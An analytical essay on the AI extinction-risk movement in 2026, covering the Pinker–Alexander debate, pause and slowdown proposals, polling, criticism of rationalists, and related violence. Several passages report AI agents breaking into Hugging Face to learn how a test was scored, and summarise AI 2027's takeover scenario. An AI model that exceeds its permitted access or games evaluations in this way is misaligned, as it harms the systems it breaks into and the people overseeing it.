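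Amodei, who ran Anthropic, the company Coxon had left, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed to placing outside evaluators inside the company without waiting for its rivals. Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay within hours.

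The movement's writers found politicians much easier to reach after that. Nate Soares told New York magazine's Intelligencer that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In September he went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six came through the room, asking questions such as "How much time do we have?" On 30 September Daniel Kokotajlo and METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a Senate subcommittee on rogue AI.

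A pseudonymous observer whom Mowshowitz quotes wrote that the senators already knew the details of the Hugging Face break-in and wanted both new laws and stricter liability. One senator asked whether Congress should make it illegal for AI to improve itself. Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about self-improving AI on a blog in 2008, eighteen years earlier. The observer was sympathetic to the witnesses and said these senators were a small part of Congress.

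### Pinker and Alexander

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had argued since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that fear of extinction by AI rests on confused ideas. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged him to debate it in public. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he thinks formal debates reward clever put-downs, and he set out his arguments there instead. He repeated that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", including the paperclip machine. Alexander answered with an open letter of his own.

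Pinker argues first that pessimists treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals to dull humans, clever humans, AI, and finally omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that such a system can learn about the world only by observing it and running experiments.

Alexander answered that his case doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will eventually surpass humans. He added that different abilities tend to rise together. Psychologists have found this in humans, other primates and rats, and in one study of AI models a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in scores on any benchmark. If the rest of the variation is unrelated across benchmarks,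 scores on any two of them would have a correlation of about 0.8, so a model that is better at translation will usually be better at programming too.

Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that a scale needs equal steps. When the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, he assumed that both belong on a single scale. But Alexander's argument doesn't need equal steps, because one system can be ranked above another if it does every task at least as well. He borrows an example from a 2017 spoof paper, which argued that machines can never be larger than humans because size has several dimensions. It may be unclear whether a tall, thin person is bigger than a short, fat one, but a cruise ship is bigger than both.

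Ranking past models doesn't show that a future one will beat people at everything, though. The models' abilities may rise together partly because companies with more chips also have more data and train their models on every kind of task. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, rejects the single scale and draws conclusions that are awkward for both men. It argues that even a very capable AI should sometimes fail at an obvious task, so such a failure doesn't prove that it lacks general intelligence, and that an excellent score on an IQ test doesn't prove broad ability. Alexander accepts that AI is now better than people at some things and worse at others. He expects this to be temporary, because if every skill keeps improving, even AI's weakest skill will eventually pass the human level.

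Pinker's record is partly relevant to whether every skill will keep improving, since he had doubted it before. In 2022 he and Alexander discussed GPT-3 with several others, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson wrote afterwards that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's mistakes, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. For example, GPT-3 could not reliably count the trophies on a table after someone puts down two and then adds one. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. Pinker answered "Perhaps, though I doubt it" in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more*. He thought enormous training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world.

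GPT-4 could solve the problem about adding trophies. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AIs would improve exponentially, and pointed out that those of the day could not work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Later models could work this out too. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that Pinker now admits he underestimated how capable language models would become.

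Alexander clearly won on the specific forecasts. But Pinker had hedged in 2022, and added that even a model without these faults would not necessarily be close to AGI. His failed forecasts show that he could not reliably tell where the limit was, though there may still be one. Alexander himself expects progress to level off eventually. He claims only that nobody has a good reason to think this will happen just below human ability.

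Pinker's point about experiments is stronger, and Alexander's examples of better test scores don't answer it. The need for experiments also slows the researchers in *AI 2027*. The LessWrong commenter who objected to costly measures made a bolder version of the argument. He described a task at which human intelligence succeeds 10 per cent of the time and unlimited intelligence only 20 per cent, and claimed that conquering the planet would involve thousands of tasks like it. With just five such tasks in a row, unlimited intelligence would raise the chance of success from one in 100,000 to only about one in 3,000. But a patient AI would probably look for a route with fewer such steps. In *AI 2027*, for example, people hand over control of their armies voluntarily.

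Pinker also holds that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and assume that an AI will pursue one goal obsessively. The usual rationalist answer to the first point is instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a machine to enjoy power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, seem to have been trying only to learn how a test was scored. His objection to the single obsessive goal is better, because a system that balances many aims, including obeying its owners, has less reason to go to extremes.

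Pinker (2026) returned to the argument on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with the passage from *AI 2027* in which the AI kills nearly everyone. He joked that 2027, the authors' most likely year, was about six weeks away. He acknowledged that their median dates were later, but the joke still confuses the arrival of very powerful AI with the killing, which the story puts in mid-2030.

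Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that awards points to both men, quotes Pinker calling such figures "moods with decimal points". Pinker is right that nobody can derive these numbers from data, and researchers' answers shift with the wording of the question. But calling a scenario preposterous is also an estimate of its likelihood, and leaving out the number doesn't make that estimate better supported.

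Robbins notes that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI agents seriously and wants independent oversight and human control. Alexander also wants an international agreement to slow development. Someone who accepts Pinker's view of extinction could still support much of what Alexander proposes.

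### Stop, slow down or stay inside

People who expect a catastrophe disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky, Soares and PauseAI want a complete stop, because they think that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that a slower race would end the same way. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for a slowdown. Coxon took a similar view and wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American laboratories "more viable".

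A slowdown is easier to start than a worldwide stop because a few companies can begin it, but it leaves open what China would do. Amodei's proposal included conditions about China and controls on chip exports. China rejected his call, according to a Rest of World report that Shapira lists in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. A worldwide stop would be even harder to negotiate, though its supporters, unlike Amodei, can offer China a deal in which America stops too.

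Hubinger still works at Anthropic despite the odds he gives. The common argument that only careless people would build AI if careful ones left is more convincing for some jobs than for others. If an alignment researcher resigns, the company loses safety work. But Robert O'Callahan, who left Google that autumn, had been on a team that designed chips to make AI faster and cheaper, so by staying he would have helped speed up what he feared.

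Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* is harsher on the insiders. It points out that most of those who predict doom keep going to work, and argues that they want the public to accept AI as inevitable and discuss only how to build it. That fits some executives, but not the 1,300 employees who asked the government to slow their own companies down.

### What moved public opinion

In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, and was still 50 per cent in June 2025. The increase came as millions of people first used ChatGPT and as the Time article and the Statement on AI Risk appeared, so the polls can't be used to separate their effects. Concern did not grow in the following two years, although MIRI was by then working mainly to persuade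 the public.

By early October 2026 opinion had moved again. Mowshowitz quotes figures from David Shor, a Democratic pollster:

- 80 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job losses within five to ten years.
- 64 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.
- AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year.
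- It still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime.

Another national poll he mentions found that nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. Mowshowitz, who wants the public to be alarmed, doubted that the full shift would remain after adjusting for the amount of news coverage.

The movement's arguments can't explain the timing by themselves, because they had hardly changed since 2014. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, attributes the fear of extinction mainly to science fiction. That can't explain the timing by itself either, because people had been watching films about murderous machines for decades. A real attack by AI agents was new in 2026, as were the resignations and chief executives' requests to go slower that followed it.

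Fear of job losses explains another part of the shift. More voters expected AI to cause mass unemployment than to threaten human survival. A voter who wants AI to slow down because of jobs may never have encountered a rationalist argument such as instrumental convergence.

The writing probably had more influence on the few people whose words then reached everyone else. It persuaded Casar before the break-in, Hubinger had come from MIRI, and Altman was recommending *Superintelligence* in 2015. Some executives had learned the argument from the movement, so the executives' statements are not an entirely separate cause. The writing also gave journalists a ready explanation when the incidents came. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, first published in the political magazine The Dispatch, explains P(doom), the paperclip machine and Yudkowsky to general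 readers to make sense of that summer's news.

### Was the alarm coordinated?

In October 2026 The Stanford Review claimed that effective altruists had planned the campaign for a slowdown and had exploited the break-in, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to gain influence. Much of its evidence is about personal and financial ties. It reports that a leader of Guidelight spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016, that Encode AI gets money from two funders linked to Jaan Tallinn, and that METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in, have founders and staff from the movement. It also reports that Lieu and another congressman who introduced an AI bill had both received donations from Anthropic.

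The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, but three accounts reposted the thread within 15 minutes, including those of Kokotajlo and Encode AI's general counsel.

The timing shows that Coxon prepared his announcement with a newspaper and suggests that he told some allies beforehand, as whistleblowers and campaigners often do. The connections are much weaker evidence of coordination, because effective altruist donors have paid for a large share of all AI safety work, and almost any two organisations in the field would have such links whether or not they planned anything together. By the same method, someone could connect the Stanford Review to the Singularity Institute, because Peter Thiel co-founded the Review and funded the institute's conferences. The article quotes no reply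 from the people it names, and concedes that their recommendations might reduce the risk of extinction.

Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, called the wider attacks on effective altruism ad hominem and described them as the main tactic for stopping the change in opinion. He is right that a person's friends don't determine whether AI is dangerous, but those friendships do affect how far the public should rely on an investigation that cannot easily be repeated. Readers of the METR and Redwood report can also fairly ask who paid the investigators. But OpenAI, which had a strong incentive to play down the incident, also concluded that its own agents had carried out the attack.

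A different accusation is that AI companies spread the alarm themselves, to advertise their products or to win rules that shut out competitors. Alexander (2026) replied in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. He also pointed out that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

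That is a good answer to the claim that the fear is invented, but it doesn't settle what the companies want from regulation. Later that autumn, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #191* that it resembled the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, but was weaker.

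## Criticism of the movement as a religion, an ideology or a closed circle

Other critics focus more on why people believed the alarm about AI than on how it spread. They have described the rationalists as a religion without a god, heirs of eugenics, and a circle of like-minded people who trust bad forecasters. Since 2025, critics have also been able to cite several killings and a firebombing.

### The comparison with religion

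An essay for the Social Science Research Council draws on Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, who compared writing about AI with ancient texts about the end of the world. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec imagine a paradise built by machines. In such stories, upheaval comes first and makes the paradise possible, as in many Jewish and Christian texts. *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Singler and Watts, 2024) suggests that AI can be seen as a millenarian project, one that expects a transformed world, because its ultimate goal always seems to lie in the future.

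Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, has studied believers directly. She read LessWrong without taking part and attended a two-day transhumanist conference of about 60 people at a British university. One speaker there said that technology should put an end to suffering, and told the young academics in the audience to do more about it than write articles. The organisers were looking for a single rule to guide all ethical decisions. When Singler said this sounded like religious talk of a god as the basis of morality, they strongly denied it.

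Singler looked at the reaction on LessWrong to Roko's basilisk, a hypothetical superintelligence that punishes people who did not help to build it. The idea resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because unbelief might bring endless punishment. Some members noticed the likeness and said they had heard the same story in Sunday school. In the 2016 survey of LessWrong readers, 84 per cent held no religious views but only 30 per cent came from families without any, so most would have known the older religious stories. Singler also compares the effective altruists' pledge to give away a tenth of their income to a religious tithe.

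One conference and one notorious post are a small sample. But even if the likeness ran through everything rationalists write, it would not show that they are wrong. Yudkowsky argued in "Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence" (2007) that a claim doesn't become false because foolish people believe it. Any real danger to everyone that also leaves some hope of rescue will sound like an apocalypse, as nuclear war does.

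Singler's method doesn't require her to say whether the believers are right. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, a study of chatbots that talk about spiritual matters, Shanahan and Singler (2024) call their approach "ontologically neutral". They trace where the ideas and images come from without judging whether they are true. In *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope*, Singler says she has spent much of the past ten years considering where her own opinion falls between existential hope and existential despair.

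The comparison with religion is more useful for asking how believers respond when a prophecy fails. The Millerites, an American Christian movement, expected Christ to return in 1844, and some of them reinterpreted the prophecy when he did not. Yudkowsky's early target dates also passed. But the *AI 2027* forecasters graded their own mistakes and have moved their dates both earlier and later, as people following evidence would.

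Yudkowsky expects AI to mostly behave well until it is strong enough to win. This is harder to defend as a testable claim, because years of good behaviour would be very little evidence against it. The same problem would arise if AI really were hiding a danger, so it is a reason to distrust confident claims on either side.

### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics research, and Émile Torres, the philosopher who left the movement, published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in April 2024. They argue that seven overlapping ideologies drive the race to build AGI, and that the race has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope that humanity will spread through the universe and merge with its technology. Longtermists hold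 that improving the far future is a leading moral priority.

Their historical argument goes roughly like this:

1. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society.
2. Modern transhumanists left the improvement of human beings to individual choice and new technology, but kept the aim.
3. The Extropians of the 1990s were transhumanists, and the later movements drew members and ideas from them.
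4. People from those movements founded, funded or staffed the companies that are trying to build AGI.

Critics also cite Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, which listed "dysgenic" pressures, the idea that less intelligent people might have more children, among the possible threats. In the mid-1990s he made a racist claim about intelligence in an email to the Extropians. He apologised for it in 2023.

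The third step is largely right. Yudkowsky started out on the Extropians' mailing list with an interest in enhancing human intelligence. He still hopes that a halt to AI would give people time to enhance the intelligence of some humans, who might then solve alignment. The fourth step is right about several founders and funders, but the bundle is so broad that at least some of them were likely to belong to it.

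The link to eugenics depends on what the word covers. Governments that practised eugenics forcibly sterilised people they considered unfit, and the Nazi government murdered many of them. Parents who choose among their own embryos don't coerce anyone. Critics answer that ranking people by intelligence harms those at the bottom even without coercion. That is a serious argument about genetic enhancement, but it has little to do with whether an AI might escape its makers' control.

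*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes two objections to the TESCREAL thesis. The first is that it treats distinct ideas as the same. The label covers both people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and Yudkowsky, who wants governments to be ready to bomb data centres to prevent it. Knowing that someone is a "TESCREAList" therefore doesn't tell you what they want done about AI. The second objection is that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe.

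Gebru and Torres have a better argument about the present, which doesn't depend on the history. They say that dreams of utopia distract companies from the people their products already harm, and that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything. They would instead build AI for specific, well-defined tasks. This is close to what Karnofsky proposed in 2012, and Grace also thought that milder systems would be safer.

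Bristow and colleagues trace part of the quarrel to values. People who worry about extinction tend to count everyone equally, including people not yet born, and try to protect the greatest number. Their critics tend to give priority to those who already bear most of society's burdens. The two groups can therefore agree about what AI can do and still disagree about which harms matter most. If an AI wrongly refuses poor applicants a loan, the first group will usually rank that far below a small chance of extinction, while the second may think it urgent because it is happening now to people with little power.

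### Whether the community rewards agreement

The same critics say that researchers worried about extinction are mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds, and that they mistake their own concerns for humanity's. LessWrong's surveys confirm that men outnumber women. Earlier, Ahmed and colleagues found a community whose members read the same few books and built on each other's posts without peer review.

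LessWrong members often rewarded dissent, which is evidence against the charge that the community simply rewarded agreement. Their votes made Karnofsky's attack on the Singularity Institute one of the most popular posts on the site up to that time. Christiano, Grace, Pope and Barnett all became well known there partly by disagreeing with Yudkowsky. In "Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate" (2009), Yudkowsky complained that rationalists objected too readily. When his institute appealed for money on a mailing list, people who declined explained why in public, but donors told him privately, so other readers saw only the refusals.

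However, both sides in these disputes usually assumed that AGI is possible, that intelligence is a general ability that a machine can have much more of, and that it makes sense to state the chance of doom as a number. Bristow and colleagues list other questions that divide people who think about AI, such as whether anyone can quantify intelligence, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and how much choice people have over where technology goes. Members of a forum can argue fiercely about takeoff speed for years and leave those questions mostly to outsiders.

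Shared assumptions also reduce how much a large number of believers should impress anyone. If *n* people make estimates that are equally reliable, and *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors, their average is worth about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent estimates. For a hundred people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1, this comes to about nine. If the correlation is 0.5, it comes to two. Nobody has measured *r* for rationalists, but common reading and friendships must raise it. It is probably well above zero among their critics too, who also share training, colleagues and favourite books.

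Agreement between people from different circles is therefore worth more. The joint article by Narayanan, Kapoor and several people who wrote *AI 2027* is a good example, because the two groups disagree about much else.

### Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster

Many people who cannot judge the technical arguments rely on someone who can, and for years that was often Yudkowsky. In June 2022 the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* that they gave his opinion too much weight. Garfinkel's clearest examples were Yudkowsky's early forecasts about nanotechnology, his early forecasts of his own institute's chances of building a superhuman AI by around 2010, and his expectation in 2008 that a small project would leap far ahead without much computing power.

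Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive even though they had large gaps, and had been slow to acknowledge his own mixed record. Garfinkel admitted that he had concentrated on Yudkowsky's failures to balance the praise readers had already heard.

Yudkowsky's defenders could answer that he made the early forecasts in his late teens and early twenties and later disowned them. This reply is fair but incomplete, because he was very confident then in a long chain of reasoning that few people could check, and he now asks readers to trust another such chain.

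Defenders can also point out that Yudkowsky took superintelligence seriously long before most academics did. When DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, he claimed it as some support for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. Starting with only the rules of Go, the program needed about three days of practice against itself to overtake the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson's picture of AI would suggest that DeepMind needed to buy pieces of skill from other firms, but it did not, and the program's design was simple and general.

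The evidence since 2022 is mixed. Yudkowsky's forecast about the olympiad medal was closer than Christiano's, and agents that broke into a company to learn how a test was scored behaved much more like the systems he had warned about than like obedient tools. But the leading AIs have needed enormous numbers of chips, and several companies have stayed within months of one another, so his 2008 forecast looks less accurate than it did.

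None of these results tests the most important claim, that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky has a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan on whether unaligned AI will end the world by the start of 2030. Caplan paid him $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if it has not. These terms resemble an ordinary loan at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation, so someone who needed the money might accept them even if he thought the end quite unlikely.

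Garfinkel criticised deference, so his criticism applies most to readers who quote Yudkowsky's probability without following his argument. Kokotajlo's forecasting record is considerably better than Yudkowsky's, while Pinker, a sceptic, underestimated language models. A reader who distrusts Yudkowsky because of his record should therefore check a sceptic's record too before trusting that person instead.

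### The Zizians and other closed groups

In January 2025 two killings on opposite sides of the United States drew attention to a small group that newspapers call the Zizians. Its central figure, Jack LaSota, blogged under the name Ziz. "The Delirious, Violent, Impossible True Story of the Zizians" (2025), by Evan Ratliff in Wired, traces the group's history. LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area out of concern about the danger from AI, went to events at the Center for Applied Rationality, and then turned against both the center and MIRI. In November 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others after the four came in masks and robes to protest at one of the center's retreats.

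The group took some ideas from rationalist decision theory and combined them with a militant veganism and a theory that the two halves of the brain can hold different personalities. Reporters have linked it to six deaths:

- In November 2022, according to prosecutors, tenants in Vallejo, California, attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, with blades. He survived and shot one of them dead.
- At the end of that year someone shot a married couple, the parents of one of LaSota's associates, at their home in Pennsylvania.
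- On 17 January 2025 someone stabbed Lind to death, before he could testify about the first attack.
- Three days later a traffic stop in Vermont ended in a gunfight that killed a Border Patrol agent, David Maland, and one of the people he had stopped.

Prosecutors charged one person with murdering Lind and another over the shooting in Vermont. In February 2025 police in Maryland arrested LaSota and two companions on trespassing and weapons charges unrelated to the killings. One of the companions was the Pennsylvania couple's daughter, who has denied killing her parents.

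Several members of the group had met through the rationalist movement, and the group argued in its vocabulary. The dead were a landlord, a tenant, a retired couple, a border agent and a traveller, but nobody has shown that any of them died because of a belief about superintelligence. Rationalists had excluded LaSota and published warnings about the group well before 2025.

Former members have called other groups in or near the movement cults, as well as the Zizians. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, interviewed former members of several such groups for "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?", an article in Asterisk (2025). Brennan thought that the Sequences seem to promise readers a way of thinking that will help them save the world. Newcomers then find that nobody can tell them how to do it, which leaves them open to anyone who claims to know. The groups that went wrong tended to live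 and work together, see few outsiders and spend long hours analysing each other's minds. Groups with a concrete task were safer, because members could tell from results in the outside world when they were mistaken.

Yudkowsky had warned more generally in "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult" (2007) that any group with a shared purpose drifts towards flattering its leaders and driving out doubters unless its members keep working against this. Brennan's account helps explain why knowing the warning was not enough. People who have studied bias can still be lonely or exhausted, and they may have moved in with the only people whose opinions matter to them.

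In 2023 Time and Bloomberg also published women's accounts of sexual harassment or abuse in effective altruist and Bay Area rationalist circles. The reports suggest that misconduct was harder to deal with where the same few people could be someone's employer, housemate and partner, but they can't show whether it was more common there than in other young, mostly male communities.

### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

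The case most directly related to fear of extinction began at about four in the morning on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Within an hour, they say, he was hitting the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair, and he told guards that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that nobody was hurt and that police found him carrying kerosene, incendiary devices and a document that warned of "our impending extinction". Its author wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he "must lead by example".

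Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026), and he also faces federal charges. KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held as defense* reports that his public defender called the incident "a property crime, at best". She has since said that he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026). In June police were looking for a young woman who had telephoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout and who they thought might be a co-conspirator, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).

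Two days after the firebombing, police answered reports of gunfire near Altman's house and arrested a man and a woman. According to The Federal's *Gunfire near OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home*, police booked the pair for negligent discharge of a firearm and had not confirmed any connection with the firebombing. The gunfire is therefore poor evidence about the effects of anybody's ideas, although newspapers often describe it as a second attack on Altman.

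Moreno-Gama's known ties are to the public forums of two campaigns against AI. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he had joined PauseAI's Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said that none of the messages contained an explicit call to violence and that he had no role in the organisation. Its moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message and banned him after the attack, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026). On the forum of Stop AI, a smaller group that favours civil disobedience, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

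Both groups and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack. Altman posted a photograph of his husband and child, hoping to discourage the next attacker. He wrote that fear of AI was justified but asked people to tone down their rhetoric.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told Goldman that people who keep insisting extinction is imminent should not be surprised when someone takes extreme action. She thinks this rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious followers even if it never mentions violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He compared them to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines after nobody listened to their complaints.

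PauseAI similarly argues that more people will act alone if they have no peaceful ways to act. The case of Sam Kirchner partly supports this, since activist groups enforced their rules against him but could no longer restrain him once he was outside them. Holly Elmore expelled him and another activist from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law, and they founded Stop AI. In November 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted one of Stop AI's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. After callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI, the company told its staff to shelter in place. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing the following April.

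Weiss-Blatt and Lubrano may both be right, because a belief that very rarely makes anyone violent can still lead to violence if enough people hold it. Suppose that a hundred million people come to fear extinction by AI, and that this fear raises each person's chance of attacking someone from one in a hundred million to one in ten million. The expected number of attackers rises from one to ten, while 99.99999 per cent of the believers remain peaceful. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, his fear of AI may have affected whom he attacked more than whether he attacked anyone.

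Most of the movement's reasoning implies that the belief does not *justify* violence. Yudkowsky thinks several companies would soon be able to build a dangerous AI even if the leading one stopped, so by his account killing one chief executive would save nobody. In "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)" (2008), he argued that people evolved to find excuses for seizing power and hurting rivals, so someone who works out that a murder would help humanity should suspect the calculation.

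That argument against violence is sound, but it requires readers to distrust themselves, and the movement has also taught them to follow an argument to a strange conclusion. Leaders who tell the public that everyone will die have good reason to repeat it at least as often as they give that warning.

### What the origin of a belief can show

A social explanation of a belief mainly affects how much weight to give other people's agreement. Suppose a reader thinks a claim about AI has a 10 per cent chance of being true (odds of one to nine) and then learns that a group of thoughtful people believe it. If such people are four times as likely to believe the claim when it is true as when it is false, the odds rise to four to nine, or about 31 per cent.

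The reader then discovers that the group would have believed the claim whether or not it was true, because their friends did or because it gave their lives a purpose. Their belief is now no evidence, and the estimate goes back to 10 per cent. To push it lower, a critic would have to show that the group is more likely to believe the claim when it is *false*, and neither Singler's fieldwork nor the history of transhumanism shows that.

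Knowing who is missing from a group can also suggest which mistakes to look for. A community of young, secular programmers may overrate problems that look like programming and miss what a nurse or a trade unionist would notice about how institutions change. An investigator's friendships are also a reason to want a second investigation. But critics still have to find the mistake in the argument or the evidence.

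The same applies to optimists' motives. Employees of AI companies may own shares that are worth more if AI turns out well, and Kurzweil could escape death if his forecasts came true. The young Yudkowsky expected to become a superintelligence, which gave him a similar motive for believing that superintelligences would be ethical. He gave up that belief because he found a gap in the argument for it.
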